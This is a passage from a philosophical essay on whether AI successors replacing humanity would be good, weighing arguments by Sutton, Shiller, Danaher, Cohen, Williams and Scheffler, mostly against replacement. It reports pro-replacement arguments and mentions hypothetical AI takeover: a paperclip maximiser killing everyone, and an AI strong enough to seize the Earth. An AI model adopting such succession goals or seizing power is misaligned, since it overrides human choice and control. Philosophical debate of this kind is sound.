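He concludes that AI, or people augmented by AI, will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. The steps are plausible, but "inevitably" is too strong. Researchers don't always do everything they can. Biologists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys about twenty years later, yet nobody is known to have cloned a human baby, even though there is no world government to forbid it. Superintelligence will be harder to stop because it has far more money behind it than cloning does. Power also doesn't always go to the most intelligent. The physicists who built the first atomic bombs had little say in how governments used them. A superintelligence would have a much larger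 advantage in intelligence over a president than a physicist has, so the last step is more convincing for AI than for people.

Even if Sutton is right about all of this, people could survive the transfer of power he forecasts. Gorillas still exist after a long time under human power, though they have lost much of their forest. A correct forecast also doesn't determine how people should feel about the result, since the certainty of death, for example, is no reason to look forward to it.

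Welcoming succession also requires believing that what comes afterwards will be good. Sutton suggests looking at it from "the point of view of the universe". He thinks the universe has passed through great stages, in which stars formed from dust, planets formed around them, and life arose. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, but people are now designing intelligent beings that can design others in turn. He thinks humanity should be proud of starting this new stage. He also thinks people have a poor record and warns against feeling entitled to the future because they were here first.

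But a new stage can be important without being good. Patel pointed out that a Russian in the 1900s might have had every reason to want the tsar gone and still wanted to know what would replace him. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, and that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". He said it feels like a choice whether to celebrate AI systems as humanity's offspring or be horrified by them. If it is only a choice, someone who chooses horror isn't mistaken. To persuade her, a successionist needs to argue that the successors' lives would be worth more than the human lives they replaced.

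### The case that successors would live better

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, rests on two assumptions about technology. The first is that people will be able to create artificial minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, love and creativity. The second is that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, arbitrary prejudice and bodies that fall apart with age. Evolution gave people these failings because it favoured survival over well-being, and a designer wouldn't have to repeat them.

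Shiller adds the moral principle that if people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations with comparatively little sacrifice, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist. The last clause addresses a well-known puzzle. A climate policy affects where people live and whom they meet, so after a century different people will have been born because of it. Those who suffer in a ruined climate therefore can't complain that the policy made them worse off, because under another policy they would never have been born. Most people still think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain. Shiller infers that this is wrong because it means choosing a future with less well-being over one with more, and that people have a similar reason to choose a better future when they can.

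Shiller argues that land, energy and materials are finite and that artificial beings could turn them into better lives than humans can, so "the good and decent thing" for humanity to do is to replace itself with them. He doesn't want anyone to be forced into this or to kill themselves. Each generation could be smaller than the last, with artificial beings for company. He leaves open whether people are obliged to do this, and allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may entitle them to have children anyway.

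One objection is that human flaws give life its depth, since there is no achievement without difficulty. Shiller replies that designers could give artificial beings whatever hardships are good for them, and that current levels of hardships such as cancer are very unlikely to be ideal. People could improve themselves instead, but he argues that repairing a body is probably harder than designing a new one, and that even perfect humans would need a lot of farmland. If diversity matters, artificial beings could differ from one another far more than people do, and a token number of humans could live on in small communities. He finds it about as plausible that people should replace all animal life as that they should replace humanity. He admits that a sceptic may take such conclusions as a reason to reject one of his assumptions.

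A sceptic could also accept the assumptions but question the scarcity. If space were divided in a way like the one Bentham's Bulldog proposes, people would keep the Earth, and beings that need neither air nor soil would lose almost nothing. Shiller could reply that the sunlight reaching Earth would still support billions of excellent lives. That reply will persuade anyone who wants as many such lives as possible. But he meant his principle to appeal to people who only want later generations to live well, and the successors could live just as well without the Earth.

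### Whether anyone would be there to enjoy it

Shiller assumes that artificial minds can be conscious. Alexander tells two stories to show why this assumption matters. In one, robots similar to those in science fiction settle the galaxy, argue about politics and build monuments, while humans stay on Earth or die out. In the other, a machine designed to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It feels nothing, makes no art and destroys every record of human history to use their atoms.

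He expects something in between and lists what he would want to know about it. Consciousness might come with any advanced intelligence, or only with a few unusual ways of processing information. A million copies of one model might form a society of individuals or something more like a hive. Any intelligent machine would have to study physics, but an AI built for one goal might have no use for music, which may be a by-product of the human brain.

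Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, thinks the worry about consciousness would also give us reason to doubt that other people are conscious. Nobody can observe another person's experience, so people infer it from behaviour, and he would judge artificial beings in the same way. But a woman who infers that a stranger is in pain also knows that he has a brain and body like hers. A language model learned to write about pain from people who had felt it, so it would probably write well about pain whether or not it felt any, which makes its behaviour weaker evidence than the stranger's. Shiller grants that it is very reasonable to doubt whether people could ever know that an artificial mind was conscious, but he warns that a better understanding of minds may one day remove that doubt.

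This uncertainty is a reason to keep people even if the successors would probably be happier. Suppose a human future is worth 1, and an artificial one is worth 5 if the successors are conscious and 0 if they aren't, with even odds. Replacement then has an expected value of 2.5. If people instead keep a tenth of the resources, and value rises in proportion to resources, the expected value is:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.35

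Accepting a loss of 6% makes it certain that the universe will contain some conscious life. Anyone who values consciousness as highly as Faggella does should be very reluctant to end the only life known to be conscious.

### Keeping what already exists

Even if we knew that the successors would be conscious and happy, Faggella's torch would still be a strange way to think of people. A torch matters only for its flame, so nothing is lost when a better torch replaces it. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen objected to valuing everything this way. In "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011), he argued that someone who values a thing has a reason to keep that very thing, even if something better could replace it.

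Cohen had used the same eraser since 1963 and didn't want a new one, even though a new one would have worked at least as well. He valued the old one because of his personal history with it. He thought other things deserve to be kept for what they are, regardless of who is attached to them. A museum that burned a good painting to make room for a slightly better one would be making a mistake about the value of paintings.

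Shiller finds it hard to see what people have that successors couldn't also have. He considers naturalness, which nobody can manufacture, but thinks it arbitrary to treat it as so important. Cohen's argument gives a reason to keep people even if successors have all the same qualities, just as a museum has reason to keep an original painting even if a copy matches it in every quality.

Shiller could answer that everyone now alive will die anyway, so if humanity fades out peacefully, nobody loses a life they would otherwise have had. But some valuable things last longer than the people who make them up. A college outlives its members, and a language outlives its speakers as long as children go on learning it. If they stop, the language dies even though nobody has harmed its speakers. Humanity could end the same way, along with nearly everything people have made for one another.

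The strength of Cohen's argument depends on how much would be gained by replacing humanity. He accepted that a large enough gain can outweigh the value of what exists, and as a socialist he did not want to keep unjust institutions. His argument might fail if the successors' lives were a thousand times better and they could exist only if humanity did not. It is much stronger if they could live elsewhere, because people would then be giving up something irreplaceable for little gain.

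### Taking humanity's side

Page would presumably call a preference for humans a prejudice, like a preference for one's own race. Alexander responds by imagining an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than people, and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own. He bets that even Page would want humanity to fight back.

He reasons that the aliens would be violating rights to life, liberty and property. This makes resistance easy to defend, because the argument doesn't depend on fondness for humans. If people invaded the aliens' planet, the aliens would be entitled to fight back too.

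Bernard Williams considered a harder case in "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006, after his death. He imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who study human history and conclude that their part of the universe will never improve until humans are removed. Williams thought the only question left would be "Which side are you on?" He also denied that anything is important from the point of view of the universe. If he was right, people who put humanity first aren't exaggerating their importance, because there is no cosmic ranking. This counts against Sutton, who asks people to step outside the human point of view without showing that there is another one they could take. The AI researcher Nina Panickssery has also defended partiality to humans.

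The trouble with Williams's question is that a segregationist could have asked a white neighbour the same thing in Alabama in 1960. Loyalty to a group can't justify everything people do for it. A father may pay for his own daughter's education rather than that of a cleverer girl next door, but he may not burn the other girl's books. Racial loyalty in Alabama was much more like burning the books, because it took rights and opportunities from people who were already there.

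Declining to create successors is a much milder kind of partiality. Beings who never exist have no interests to neglect, so people who prefer human descendants wrong nobody by refusing to build replacements. But once conscious AI systems exist, people can wrong them. Preferring humans might then justify keeping the Earth for humans, but it couldn't justify ignoring an AI's suffering just because its mind runs on silicon.

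### Whether AI could be the next generation

People also have a more self-interested reason to care whether humanity continues. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that much of what people value depends on others living after them. Danaher describes Scheffler's two thought experiments. In the first, a person will live a long, normal life but knows that an asteroid will destroy all human life thirty days after her death. In the second, everyone becomes infertile, so no more children are born, but nobody dies early.

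Scheffler thought that both discoveries would be devastating. Someone looking for a cure for cancer might see little point in going on if no one would be left to need it. In the infertility case, people would despair even though everyone they loved would live out a full life, so they evidently care about strangers who haven't been born. All this relies on how readers imagine they would feel, and some may think they would happily go on gardening. Danaher accepts that his own argument won't convince anyone who doesn't share Scheffler's reaction.

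If Scheffler is right, replacement may be much worse for people than Shiller supposes. Shiller's principle applies only when the harm to living people is comparatively small, and he thinks the last generations could be comfortable. But even with warm houses and good medical care, they could feel that most of their work had lost its purpose.

Danaher thinks artificial offspring could be the future generations people need. In the infertility case people grieve for strangers, so he concludes that genetic ties aren't what matters. In his view, the population that continues has to think in roughly the same way as humans, share many human values and carry on human projects. Robots like Data, the android in *Star Trek*, could do this, and might do it more reliably because they wouldn't fall ill. Danaher claims that creating them would give people's present lives more meaning. He doesn't claim that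 anyone is obliged to create them, and he is happy for people to have biological children as well.

The infertility case doesn't quite support his conclusion. It shows that people care about humans who aren't related to them, but it can't show that being human is irrelevant, because everyone in the story is human. A better test would be an infertile world in which the last people raised artificial children. Some of those people would surely find comfort in the children, as a childless teacher may in her pupils. That suggests AI descendants could count at least partly.

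The more the successors differed from people, the less they would count as continuing people's work. A cancer researcher's work would be useless to successors who can't get cancer. Danaher expects art and the search for knowledge to continue, but in Alexander's optimistic story the robots' art may be as far beyond people as James Joyce's *Ulysses* would be beyond a caveman. A novelist who hopes for readers in two hundred years would get little comfort from that. Faggella wants successors with kinds of value that humans can't imagine, and those successors are the least likely to carry on anything people are doing now.

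### The comparison with children

Moravec's image of intelligent machines as humanity's children is persuasive because most parents want their children to surpass them. But parents don't usually have to die for that to happen. A doctor whose daughter becomes a better doctor can attend her graduation, and the two may work in the same town for twenty years.

Children also grow up among the people they will replace, and they spend about eighteen years learning what those people care about before they have much power over them. But a company can train an AI in months and run thousands of copies the next day. If each model is much more capable than the last, its makers may have very little time to find out what it is like while they can still correct it.

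Patel told Sutton that the Nazis were human too, and that anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would hesitate to give them power, however closely related they were. He suggested treating AI as good parents treat a child, trying to make it honest and unwilling to do harm without planning its whole life. Sutton asked whether there are any values on which everyone can agree. Patel doubted it, but said that this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education. Sutton is right that children always develop values that seem strange to their grandparents, but those values have so far stayed within a fairly narrow range, and an AI's values could fall far outside it.

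It also matters whose children the successors would be. A few thousand people at a handful of companies are building the most advanced AI. They may feel something like a parent's pride in it, but a farmer in Kenya has no such connection. If her family line ended and machines from California took over her land, they would seem to her like someone else's children.

Shiller draws on the philosopher Julian Savulescu's view that parents choosing among possible children should select the one likely to have the best life. Shiller thinks this implies that they should choose an artificial child if it would be happier, and that it doesn't matter that the child would be made of silicon. But a couple choosing between two embryos want to raise a human child, and either embryo would give them one. They may not want to raise a machine. Their wish for a human child is an agent-relative reason, and people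 who want children seldom feel they must justify it by showing that their child will be the happiest being they could have made.

Comparing AI to children creates a problem for people who want AI to remain a tool. If some AI systems were conscious and people thought of them as their children, it would be hard to defend owning them, or deleting them when a newer version came out. Successionists are right to take this seriously. But the care, fair start and eventual independence that children can ask for don't require their parents to disappear.

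### Fading out by choice

People who decide to have fewer children, or none, wrong nobody. In many countries, women already have fewer than 2.1 children on average, the number needed to keep the population steady. If people freely kept making that choice until humanity died out, Cohen and Scheffler could still regret the result, but no one would have violated anyone's rights.

Humanity would take centuries to die out through low birth rates. South Korea's fertility rate in 2024 was about 0.75 children per woman, among the lowest in the world. At that rate, each generation is about 36% as large as the one before. If the whole world had the same rate, eight billion people would take about 22 generations, or about 660 years, to dwindle to one, and any generation in that time could choose to have more children.

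Some people would almost certainly refuse to take part. Suppose 99% of humanity stopped having children, but the other 1%, or 80 million people, had three per couple. Their numbers would grow by half each generation, and after about 340 years there would be eight billion people again. The Amish, who avoid much modern technology and have large families, have grown in a similar way, from about 5,000 people in North America in 1900 to more than 400,000 now.

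A successionist who respects people's right to refuse should therefore expect humans to remain, perhaps in large numbers. Anyone who wants humanity to disappear completely has to say what should happen to those who keep having children. Shiller's respect for reproductive autonomy and Sutton's wish for voluntary change both seem to rule out forcing them to stop. At the New York symposium, a biologist enthusiastic about merging people with AI told the others that only a select group would make it through the transformation, so the outcome he described would not be voluntary for everyone.

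Even a gradual decline might be less voluntary than it seemed. A couple might have no children because companies run by AI had outbid them for every house with a second bedroom. In Alexander's optimistic story, humans may die out because sex robots are more fun than real relationships. Each person does as they like, but nobody decides that humanity should end, and the companies selling the robots would contribute a lot to that outcome.

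Whoever builds a successor to humanity also makes a choice for people who never agreed to it. Once an AI is strong enough to take the Earth, a family that wants to stay can do so only if the AI lets them. Alexander says he would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that didn't want to replace people by force. A worthy successor would presumably let the family stay and have grandchildren.
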